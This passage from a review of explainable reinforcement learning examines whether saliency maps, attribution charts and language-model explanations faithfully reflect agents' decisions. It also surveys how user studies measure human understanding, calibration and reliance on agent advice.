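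The three attribution methods Afifi compared were almost equally good at finding stops that changed the decision, but they gave different reasons for it. For the plainer design, one method attributed about 60% of the influence to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while another put delivery times first. A dispatcher could get either explanation from a method that passed the same test. Across separately trained copies of the same agent, the most important stop matched only about half the time, though this may be because the copies decide differently.

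### Altering the game

People usually conclude from a bright region in a saliency map that the agent has learned to aim, plan or avoid enemies. The tests described so far don't examine such conclusions, but *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) does. It surveyed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 treated a bright region as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation for its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

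Atrey and colleagues proposed a standard form for these claims that specifies which object is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the object in the game and check whether the map and the behaviour respond as the claim implies. Atrey's team used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which a program can set the position of every object. The game itself could draw the altered screens, unlike the blurred or blackened images in a deletion test. The team trained agents on two games and tested three claims, each with three types of saliency map.

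The first claim was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the bricks at the back. The map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But the brightness faded when the team shifted the whole wall one way and grew when they shifted it the other way. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so the map is not evidence of a general skill. The agent may still have aimed at some tunnels, because the team did not measure where it sent the ball after the shift.

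In Amidar, the player covers a board of passages while avoiding enemies. The saliency map often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Rewards changed in every case, usually because the agent died early, and random scores and resets did the most harm. Yet the score's brightness followed almost the same course throughout, and changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The map correctly marked the score as important to the agent, since altering it disrupted play, but it did not show how the agent used the score or which alterations would do the most damage.

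The third claim was that enemies become brighter as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid those nearby. In 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness was statistically significant for two of the five enemies, but in opposite directions. Moving the enemies closer or further away had no meaningful effect on the brightness of any of them.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, useful for forming hypotheses, and not an explanatory one. Their three cases don't show how often claims based on saliency maps fail, because they selected the cases for unusual, interesting or popular patterns and used only two games and one training algorithm. Their central criticism still holds, because almost none of the published claims had been put to a test that could have refuted them.

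Their method also needs an editable environment, such as an engineer's simulated tank. Doctors have no comparable simulator for sepsis patients.

### Planted hints

Even as exploratory tools, saliency maps can reveal serious faults in an agent. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent on game screens with a small added patch of pixels that revealed an expert's move. Such an agent can play well without learning much about the game, so the fault is hard to detect from its play. The saliency map highlighted the patch. The researchers knew it should, because they had added the patch themselves, but for ordinary agents there is no known correct explanation to compare the map with.

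Used this way, a saliency map only needs to suggest a hypothesis, which an experiment can then settle. A developer can replace the highlighted patch with random pixels and see whether the agent plays much worse. Annasamy and Sycara ran this kind of experiment when they added an object to the screen to test whether an agent had memorised the game. Their work produced one of the three supported claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues.

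A planted patch is easy to spot, however, because it is compact, stays in one place and has nothing to do with the game. An agent in a plant may rely on a subtler shortcut, such as a maintenance flag that usually appears before an alarm, and a map could spread the flag's influence over several related sensors. A bright patch is a good reason to run a test, but an agent may still rely on a shortcut when its map doesn't show one.

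### Testing explanations as predictions

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that automates much of what Atrey and colleagues recommended. They trained three agents with different rewards in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. One agent seeks diamonds, another hoards items and the third avoids attacking monsters. Two agents may take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain the action.

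To score an explanation, a language model reads it and writes five predictions of what the agent will do, each after a particular change to the state. A program then makes each change, runs the agent and counts the correct predictions. Across 41 scenarios, a conventional dashboard of attributions and other explanations scored 0.20. A language model that wrote explanations without any tools scored 0.14, and giving it the tools only raised its score to between 0.17 and 0.18. In separate ratings, language models gave these written explanations almost perfect marks for fluency and relevance.

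The team's own method, FAX, splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests them on the agent before the user sees the text. To test the claim that the agent made a pickaxe to reach iron, for example, FAX can remove the iron from the state and check whether the action changes. This raised the score to 0.46. Having the language model revise its draft without running tests gave only 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests. FAX processed about 2.6 times as much text as the same system without verification, which makes operators wait longer.

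Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The comparison with the dashboard is also not entirely fair, because the dashboard had no state-editing tool and gave the language model less to base predictions on. Each explanation produces its own test questions, so one with a few simple claims may produce easier questions than one that covers more of the agent's behaviour.

Common sense can also raise scores on prediction tests. The team tested explanations of ordinary classifiers on three familiar data sets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would score 0.50. The language model without tools scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX, even though it had no access to the classifiers. It could often guess their outputs from what it knew about the subject. The same problem can arise whenever an explanation matches what anyone would expect of a sensible agent.

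### A no-fly zone that never moved

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) give an explanation of this kind in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*. They trained an agent to guide a simulated aircraft across a 40-by-40 nautical mile airspace, from the middle of the top edge to the middle of the bottom edge. A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles lies in the centre, at coordinates (20, 20). At each step, the agent turns 5 degrees left, turns 5 degrees right or keeps its heading. Its six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

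The explanation is a bar chart showing the gradient of the highest action value with respect to each input. In the sample flight, the bars for the zone's coordinates peak as the aircraft passes the zone, and then the bar for the distance to the target becomes the largest. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent focusing first on safety and then on the goal. They did not test this interpretation by changing the inputs.

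In the described setup, only the aircraft's initial heading varies between training flights. The zone is always in the same place, so two of the six inputs are always 20. The description may be incomplete, since the introduction mentions speed control but the list of actions omits it. But if the zone stayed fixed, the chart cannot show that the agent learned to respond to the zone's position.

The reason lies in the network's first layer. Each unit there multiplies every input by a weight and adds the results to a constant b. If u and v are the weights for the zone's coordinates, the unit computes

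z = (contribution of the other four inputs) + 20u + 20v + b

As long as the zone doesn't move, the last three terms add up to the same number. One network might have u = v = 0 and b = 2, and another u = v = 0.05 and b = 0. The sum is 2 in both, so the networks produce the same action values in every training state and fly the same routes. Yet this unit contributes to the zone's gradients only in the second network. Training doesn't favor either network, so the length of the bars depends partly on the random initial weights.

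The bars can still rise and fall during a flight, because the gradient multiplies u and v by the effect of z on the action value, which changes with the aircraft's position. Near the zone, a small difference in position can lead to a 200-point penalty, so the action value may be very sensitive to z there. The zone's bars can then grow where one would expect them to, even if the agent has only memorised a detour around the middle of the map.

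A controller who trusted the chart could reasonably expect the agent to avoid a zone opened elsewhere, such as for a military exercise. A simple test is to move the zone to (10, 20), clear of the direct route, and enter the new coordinates. An agent that uses the coordinates properly should fly almost straight, while one that has memorised its route will still go around the empty centre. Developers who want the agent to handle such changes would have to train it with zones in many places.

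*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same requirement in the two conditions it proposes for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the inputs, and the changes must be of a kind the model was trained to handle. The air traffic chart fails the second condition for the zone's coordinates. The distance to the target has a related problem, because the gradient varies that distance while holding the aircraft's position fixed, which is impossible in flight.

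Even with a moving zone, the chart would not explain why one action scored higher than another, because it attributes the value of only one action. Suppose turning left has a value of 100 and flying straight has a value of 98. The table shows how these values change when each of two inputs rises by one unit.

| Input that rises | Value of turning left | Value of flying straight on | Lead of the left turn |
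|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to target | −5 | −5 | No change |
| Heading | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The chart's bar for distance would be five times as long as its bar for heading. But distance has no effect on the choice, while one unit of heading would remove the left turn's 2-point lead. The values of all three actions may fall together near a no-fly zone, so a long bar there may only mean the aircraft is in a bad position. Afifi avoids this by computing the gradient of the gap in value between the chosen action and the best permitted alternative. This would improve the air traffic chart, but not the bars for the zone, whose weights would still be arbitrary.

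### From faithful explanations to informed readers

An explanation can pass all these tests and still mislead its reader about the agent, as the valve's Shapley values can. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that non-experts may also be unable to understand technical explanations.

The Crafter benchmark comes closest to testing a reader, but its reader is a language model with time to study the explanation. Kim and colleagues state that only a study with human participants could confirm that the higher scores mean better understanding. Afifi leaves open whether dispatchers would diagnose, accept or override routes faster with the explanations. A faithful explanation also does not show that the action was right. If an agent recommends a dangerous dose because of a faulty blood test, an accurate chart will show a long bar for that test, but the doctor still has to recognise that the result is wrong.

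## How human understanding and calibration are measured

An accurate explanation helps operators only if they read it correctly and act on it, and researchers can check this only by testing people. Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that deal directly with explainable reinforcement learning, 55 (23%) include a user study. In explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found only 128 papers with a human evaluation in a pool of 18,254. Many of these evaluations were not very informative, because they simply asked participants whether a method was explainable, yes or no, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one full of grammatical errors.

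### Objective and subjective measures

An objective measure records something researchers can check, such as whether a participant correctly predicts the agent's next action. A subjective measure records the participant's opinion, such as how satisfied she is with an explanation or how much she trusts the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers too often declare an explanation successful because people rated it highly. Ratings show what people think of an explanation, not whether it serves its purpose. They may also depend more than objective measures do on who takes part and how the questions are worded, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

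Gyevnar and Towers propose that researchers measure "actionability", the ability of an explanation to change what people do. The right measure depends on the explanation's purpose and audience. They illustrated the proposal with a small invented game but did not try the measures on participants. They make a good case for testing behaviour, but they can't show which test best predicts how someone will perform in a control room.

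### Predicting what the agent will do

In the simplest objective test, participants see a situation and an explanation, then predict what the agent will do next. The researchers run the agent and compare its action with the prediction. In Gyevnar and Towers's game, for example, a soldier protects farmers from skeletons, and the possible answers are attacking or moving in one of four directions. The test is easy to set up and suits almost any agent, although researchers have to offer a selection of answers when the action is continuous, such as setting a pump's speed.

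Operators can score well by guessing. In the tank records used earlier, the valve controller opens the valve 26% of the time on average, so an operator who always answers "shut" is right 74% of the time without understanding the controller. To account for guessing, researchers can choose a more balanced set of situations, and Gyevnar and Towers recommend a comparison group that sees no explanation. They also note that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so someone who can predict one action may still not understand the plan.

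In a harder version, participants say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For the valve controller with both inputs high, the right answer is that either input returning to normal would be enough. This is a poor test of counterfactual explanations because they often contain the answer.

Goal identification tests a broader kind of understanding. Researchers train several agents with different rewards, show a participant one agent, and ask which goal on a list it is pursuing. They know the correct answer because they wrote the rewards. Knowing the goal can matter more to an operator than predicting the next action, because the goal shapes every decision. However, the method requires training an agent for every goal, and an agent that has learned its task badly may look as if it is pursuing a different one.

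*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) applied this test to 100 participants. The survey began with questions checking that participants understood it but had no later attention checks, and several participants reported being confused by the task or the explanations. A wrong answer in such a study may mean that the explanation failed or that the participant barely read it.

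Researchers can also ask about sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, which are closer to what a supervisor needs to follow. But Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to write the correct answers themselves.

All these tests can record how long people take to answer. Response times are noisy, and a quick answer may be careless, but they still matter because operators may have only minutes to decide.

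### Finding faults and choosing between agents

To test whether an explanation helps people find the cause of a failure, researchers can build a known fault into an agent, such as a sensor it ignores, and ask participants what is wrong. They also need to include agents without faults, because otherwise a participant who suspects every agent will get a perfect score, even though she would raise constant false alarms in a control room.

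In *xSRL* (2024), 270 participants answered questions about three safe and three unsafe agents, with explanations of single decisions, of the agent's general behaviour, or of both. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. The paper presents these studies as assessments of trust, but the accuracy of the answers measures understanding, since a participant who correctly recognises an unsafe agent should trust it less.

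In another test, people see summaries of two agents and choose the better one, and researchers can check their choices against the agents' actual scores. A manager deciding which system to buy makes a similar choice. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so if 30 people make one choice each, at least 20 must be right before the chance of doing so well by guessing falls below 5%. The result also depends on how different the agents are. Someone who reliably picks the better agent may still not know when it will fail, which its operator needs to know.

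### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

The most direct test for an agent that gives advice is to mix right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each the operator accepts. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The operator works first without a dashboard and then with one. Every decision has two options, so rejecting a recommendation is correct exactly when the recommendation is wrong.

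| | Without dashboard | With dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (over-reliance) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 40 points | 25 points |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 76 + 6 = 82 |

With the dashboard, the operator rejects 12 fewer right recommendations but accepts 6 more wrong ones, a net gain of 6 correct decisions. She now accepts most of the wrong recommendations. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the dashboard increases the total harm.

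Whether the dashboard helps also depends on how often the agent is right. With the same acceptance rates and an agent that is right only half the time, correct decisions would fall from 70 to about 63 in 100. The dashboard increases the number of correct decisions only if the agent is right more than two-thirds of the time. A display can therefore look helpful in an experiment with a very accurate agent but do harm with a less accurate one.

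The smaller gap doesn't prove that the operator has become worse at judging advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, assumes that she forms an impression of each recommendation and accepts those above a certain threshold. Her ability to tell right from wrong advice is then

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The result is 1.09 without the dashboard and 1.12 with it, so her judgement has barely changed. She has simply lowered her threshold, and telling her that the agent is right 80% of the time might have had the same effect. By either measure, the dashboard has not helped her to tell good advice from bad.

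A trust rating would not show any of this. Suppose her rating rises from 3 to 4 out of 5 once she has the dashboard. The increase matches her behaviour, since she now accepts 90 recommendations instead of 72, but it doesn't show that 6 of the additional 18 are wrong. A second operator might accept all 80 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and make 90 correct decisions. A third might accept 90 at random, which would result on average in 72 right acceptances, 18 wrong ones and 74 correct decisions. All three accept the same number and could give a rating of 4.

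The example is simpler than most real decisions. A doctor who rejects a wrong dose may choose another wrong dose, so researchers also have to score the final decision.

### How far advice moves an estimate

When the decision is a number, such as a dose, an operator can follow the advice partway. Researchers can ask for her own estimate first, then show the advice and ask for a final answer. The influence of the advice is

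(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a doctor first plans to give 200 millilitres of fluid, sees a recommendation of 600 and settles on 300, her influence score is 100/400, or 0.25. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

The formula becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If she plans 500 millilitres, the agent recommends 510 and she settles on 520, the score is 2, although she changed the dose by only 20 millilitres. A few such scores can distort an average. The mean of the two scores, 0.25 and 2, is 1.125, which suggests that the doctor goes further than the agent recommends. If the agent also recommends 500, the formula divides by zero.

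Researchers can drop cases in which the two numbers nearly match, but these are the cases in which advice confirms the doctor's view and may make her more confident. Another solution is to fit a single slope to all cases, which gives more weight to those where advice and first estimate are far apart:

slope = Σ (final − initial)(advice − initial) / Σ (advice − initial)²

For the same two cases the slope is 0.25, a much more plausible summary.

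Neither version accounts for whether the advice was right. A doctor who fully adopts the recommended dose scores 1 whether that dose is good or dangerous, so researchers need to calculate the score separately for right and wrong advice. The method also requires the doctor to commit to an estimate before she sees the advice, which may make her think harder than she would on a ward where the recommendation is already on the screen.

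### Changes with repeated use

Most of these measures come from a single session, but an operator may use a dashboard for years. She may gradually stop checking its advice, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when it tends to be wrong. Wang and Baiocchi's *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

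An invented example can illustrate the four effects they define. In the tenth week of a trial, operators who have never had the dashboard make 76 correct decisions out of 100. Those who see it for the first time that week make 82, those who have used it throughout make 74, and those who have just lost it after using it for nine weeks make 71.

- The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 82 − 76 = +6.
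- The habituation effect is the change due to earlier use, here 74 − 82 = −8.
- The global effect compares constant use with no use, here 74 − 76 = −2, and is the sum of the first two.
- The skilling effect compares people who have lost the tool with people who never had it, here 71 − 76 = −5.

A one-day experiment would measure only the gain of six and miss the later decline. Many trials randomly show or hide the advice for each case, so the same person works both with and without it. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results when people adapt, because earlier advice can also influence their decisions without it. They propose assigning some people to use the tool throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. All four effects can then be estimated, though the estimates can be less precise.

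### What ratings add

Researchers still need to ask people what they think of the explanations. An operator who dislikes a display may never open it, however well it performs in tests. Gyevnar and Towers also want to know whether people who feel confident are right, because an explanation that leaves them with firm but false beliefs can be worse than no explanation.

To check this, researchers can ask participants how sure they are of each answer, sort the answers by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of answers that are right:

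calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n the total. Suppose an operator is 90% sure of ten predictions and 60% sure of ten others, and gets six right in each group. The errors are 0.3 and 0, so the average is 0.15. Her confidence also gives her no help in deciding which predictions to check, because she is right equally often when she feels sure and when she doesn't.

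Ratings are most useful alongside a performance test, since the two can diverge. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counted the correct answers of 116 participants and collected their ratings of the explanations. It stated separate hypotheses for performance and ratings, so it could have found that people preferred charts but performed better with animations.

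The wording of a rating also matters, because trust in an explanation is different from trust in the agent. A doctor may trust a chart showing that the agent relied on a faulty blood test, and therefore reject the dose the agent recommends. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), 81 participants first predicted an agent's behaviour and then rated the explanations on five-point scales for understandability, usefulness, trust and other qualities.

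### Trust ratings in recent papers

Some recent papers treat agreement or trust ratings as evidence of calibration. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER, which uses Shapley values to turn an agent's policy into a simpler, readable model. In the user study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning received a decision tree that imitates an agent playing Ms. Pacman. They worked out the tree's choice in four situations, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "I would fully rely on this model's decisions with strong confidence".

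Qian and Zhao describe the rating as part of a "trust calibration task". Measuring calibration would require comparing each participant's trust with how often the tree or the agent was right. The task as they describe it does not include this comparison, so a participant who gives a bad model 5 out of 5 raises the average rating without being counted as poorly calibrated.

The accuracy test is also a limited measure of understanding, because it compares participants' answers with the tree's output, not the original agent's action. The inputs have no recognisable meaning, so participants check, for instance, whether "feature 12" is below 14,173.283 and follow the matching branch. Someone could do this perfectly without knowing anything about the game. They would also predict the agent's action correctly only when the tree and the agent agree, and in a second game one of the trees matched its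 agent in 54.7% of situations.

*ReShap* reports a study of the same design with 50 participants. The four questions printed in the paper give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree it refers to starts by testing feature 13. The tree in Qian and Zhao's paper splits on exactly those three features, so the participants may have judged that tree instead. If so, their answers and trust ratings are not evidence about ReShap's own tree.

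*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) combined ratings with a better test of prediction. Its method draws a graph of how the numbers of different units in a strategy game influence one another. Eight experienced strategy-game players used it and then rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. The graphs for single situations averaged 4.63 for helping players understand the agents and 4.38 for confidence that the agents would act as the explanations suggested. The graph of the whole game averaged 4.50 for understanding. The difference between 4.50 and 4.63 is equivalent to one of the eight players choosing one point higher.

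Most of the statements are about whether the explanations were clear, sufficient or consistent with the agent's strategy, and none measures whether players could tell good moves from bad ones. Two arrows that formed a loop confused one expert until the experimenter explained them, so that player's ratings may partly reflect help that an operator on a night shift would not have.

In the prediction test, the experts were right in eight of eight cases with the graph and four of eight without it. If each expert answered one question under each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. Chance alone would produce a result this one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and say that the sample was too small for statistical comparisons. One sample question was which unit would be affected first if the enemy built more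 of another, and a participant may be able to read the answer directly from the graph's arrows. Because every prediction made with the graph was correct, the study could not show whether experts using the graph felt less sure when they were mistaken.

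## Experiments with lay participants

Researchers usually test explanations of reinforcement-learning agents in games, with students or paid online workers as participants. In a game, they can give an agent a known goal or a known fault and then mark participants' answers as right or wrong. Newcomers can also take part after only a few minutes of instruction.

### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

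*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested saliency maps and reward bars, which break down an action's value by goal, separately and together. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most participants (78%) had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

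The team built a simple game in which the agent must attack one of four quarters of the map at every turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies. Each participant worked through the same 14 decisions in a two-hour session. For each decision, they predicted which quarter the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation, so an explanation could only help them with later decisions. One group saw only the game and the score, while the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent makes its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions as a measure of each person's mental model.

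People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 such experiments (p = 0.005). Neither explanation produced a significant gain on its own. This does not establish that both are necessary, because people who saw only one may have done almost as well as people who saw both. Everyone who saw reward bars, taken together, did significantly better than everyone who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

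The reward bars also helped some people find a fault. The trained agent attacked allies only when it had no other choice, yet its bars showed heavy predicted losses from harming allies even when it attacked an enemy. It had learned these values while it was still making random moves, some of which hit allies. Eight people noticed that the predicted losses were exaggerated. All eight had seen the reward bars, but they were only about one in eight of those who had. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to destruction. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps.

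No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and accuracy depended mostly on the situation. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. In four easy decisions, at least 75% of the participants without explanations were right. In three others, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. In one of these three, a participant with both explanations considered the agent's health, then friends and enemies, then which enemies had more health, and predicted wrongly. A participant without explanations correctly predicted, by simply expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy.

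People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although they had eight minutes for most decisions. An operator responding to an overloaded power line might have only five. Being able to describe the agent well would also help her little if she still could not predict its next action.

### Recognising an agent's goal in Ms. Pacman

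In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 online participants to work out what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One agent ate dots, another ate energy pills and then the ghosts, another tried to survive, and another tried to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each question showed a game screen together with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and participants chose from the four goals. They answered four questions with each of these explanations:

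- a video clip from the agent's training that begins in a similar situation and shows what the agent did next
- a chart and text with the rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps
- a sentence that states the agent's next action
- a saliency map computed with SARFA

Participants also rated their confidence in every answer. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident", and "unconfident" includes "very unconfident". Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time.

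| Explanation | Right answers | Share of answers given confidently | Confident answers that were right | Unconfident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training clip | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 38% |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 35% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 33% |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 18% |

Only the clips helped participants judge when their answers were right. With the next action or the SARFA map, they were confident in about half of their answers, but those answers were hardly better than guesses. An operator who felt this confident would have no reason to double-check her conclusion.

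Participants' ratings were also a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They rated the next-action sentence 3.50 out of 5 for helping them understand the goal, almost the same as the clips at 3.56, although they were right far less often with the sentence. The predicted rewards came second in accuracy but had the lowest rating, 3.01, so a designer relying on ratings would choose the next-action sentence over the more useful predicted rewards.

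Some of the participants' accuracy came from shortcuts. With the predicted rewards, they recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but it was the only one with negative rewards, so they could identify it by the minus sign. Accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%. With the next-action sentence, participants recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" in 36% of questions across all agents. The clips helped participants recognise every goal, though accuracy was lower for eating dots (40.5%) than for eating pills and ghosts (69.3%).

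With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagree about which objects matter for a goal. A viewer who sees highlighted dots may conclude that the agent wants to eat them, when the agent may be using them for something else. SARFA's maps did help chess players, but solving a chess puzzle means finding one good move, and SARFA explains single moves. Explanations that extend further into the future, such as the clips and the predicted rewards, are better suited to questions about goals. Every explanation in the comparison except SARFA came from earlier work by Towers, alone or with colleagues.

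The experiment had no condition without an explanation, but its design makes up for part of this. The team paired each of its 20 game screens with all four agents, so anyone who judged by the screen alone would be right 25% of the time on average. A more serious gap is that nobody watched an ordinary recording of the agent. The most successful explanation was a clip of the agent playing, so people may recognise goals just by watching behaviour. If so, an operator could learn as much from archived footage, and the method's benefit would be finding a relevant clip quickly.

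Two earlier studies also used agents with different rewards. Huber and colleagues showed people counterfactual game screens made with GANterfactual-RL and asked which two sources of reward, such as dots or ghosts, mattered most to the agent. Septon and colleagues combined policy summaries with reward decomposition and asked people to choose the better of two agents. According to Towers and colleagues, participants in both studies performed poorly but felt confident, and their self-ratings had little or no relation to their accuracy. Towers and colleagues give no figures, so we can't tell from their summary how much either explanation helped compared with another display. The results were more favourable in the COViz experiment, where reward bars and replays worked best together.

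### Finding out why a robot failed

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, obtained one of the largest gains from an explanation. Their method answers the question of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to do what the user expected. It works in three steps:

1. The user names the action she expected instead of the one the agent took.
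2. A forward world model predicts the state that this action would have led to. Many agents already learn such a model during training.
3. A reverse world model starts from the predicted state and the expected action, and generates the state that would have come before them.

The forward model estimates Pr(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and action a. The reverse model estimates Pr(s | s′, a). The researchers train it by feeding it the agent's stored experience in reverse order. Because most of this experience comes from the agent's own choices, the agent would usually choose the action in the generated state, though it may not always. A program could check this by running the agent on the generated state, as with the altered screens from GANterfactual-RL.

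Seventy online participants watched a simulated robot try and fail to make coffee in four scenarios. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that people could not rely on common sense. In each scenario, the researchers had changed something in the robot's surroundings, and participants had to say what. They chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the robot at work. One group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing what the agent had expected.

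| What the researchers had changed | Right with generated images | Right without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the robot did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

Participants took about three and a half minutes per scenario with or without the images, and those who saw them reported a lower mental workload.

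The task was unusually well suited to this explanation, however. Singh and colleagues had trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that it would fail when anything changed. An image of what such an agent expects is close to a picture of that layout, so participants could find the cause by comparing two pictures. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much, but no group received one. In a power grid or a hospital ward, conditions vary constantly, and no single picture shows what is normal. The researchers also made sure that one of the four snapshots showed the moment when the robot went wrong, whereas an operator would have to find that moment herself.

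The approach still suits operators in one respect, because they can't retrain the agent but can often change its surroundings, for example by clearing an obstruction or replacing a faulty sensor. Singh and colleagues hope the images will help people make such changes, but tested only whether people could identify the cause.

### Accepting or rejecting an update

Operators may also have to decide whether a retrained agent is better than the version they know. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this decision with 280 online participants. The agent moved around a small board, collected coloured balls worth different numbers of points, and was supposed to avoid lava. Participants corrected moves they disagreed with, and the program then replaced the agent with whichever of several pre-trained agents best matched their corrections. This happened five times.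 The researchers warned all participants that an update could make the agent worse.

After each update, three groups watched the old and new versions of the agent side by side and chose which to keep. The first group saw both versions on the board it had just corrected, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A control group was told only that the agent had changed and had to accept the new version.

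The researchers counted a choice as correct if the participant kept the version with the higher average score over 18 boards. People who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly most often. When an update was harmful, 72.7% of their choices were correct, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the familiar board. The familiar-board group thus accepted most of the harmful updates, even though they knew that updates could do harm.

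Seeing the familiar board did help people judge how the agent had changed on it. When an update improved play there, they recognised this in 89.8% of cases, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference. They also gave the explanations higher ratings for showing how their corrections had changed the agent. Overall satisfaction with the explanations hardly differed between the groups. An operator who reports a fault and then sees the new version handle that case correctly could be as satisfied as one shown the largest difference, but overlook that the agent has become worse elsewhere.

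People who saw the largest differences ended up with agents that scored 9.77 points on average, compared with 9.02 for those who saw random boards and 8.11 for the control group. The comparison with random boards is more informative because the control group could not reject an update, and part of its lower score comes from that restriction rather than the lack of a display.

Choosing the board with the largest difference can also mislead. Suppose a new version scores 1 point less than the old one on 17 boards and 10 points more on another. The program would show that board, and the viewer would reasonably keep the new version, although it is worse by 7 points in total. A display could avoid this by also showing the average over all boards. Finding the board with the largest difference requires an agreed way of scoring results and a reliable simulator, which hospitals lack.

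### Trees, text and program code

The same information can be easier or harder to use depending on its format. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) presented one policy for a simulated self-driving car as a decision tree, plain text, simplified and indented text, and program code. The policy came from a hand-written collection rather than from reinforcement learning, so all four descriptions were complete and exact. A readable tree for a neural network is usually only an imitation of it, like the one Butt and colleagues made of their battery agent.

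The 231 online participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next in each, choosing from five options. Next, they answered the same four questions again with an explanation in one of the formats. People with the tree got about 1.3 more questions right than those with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those with the plain text. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the code.

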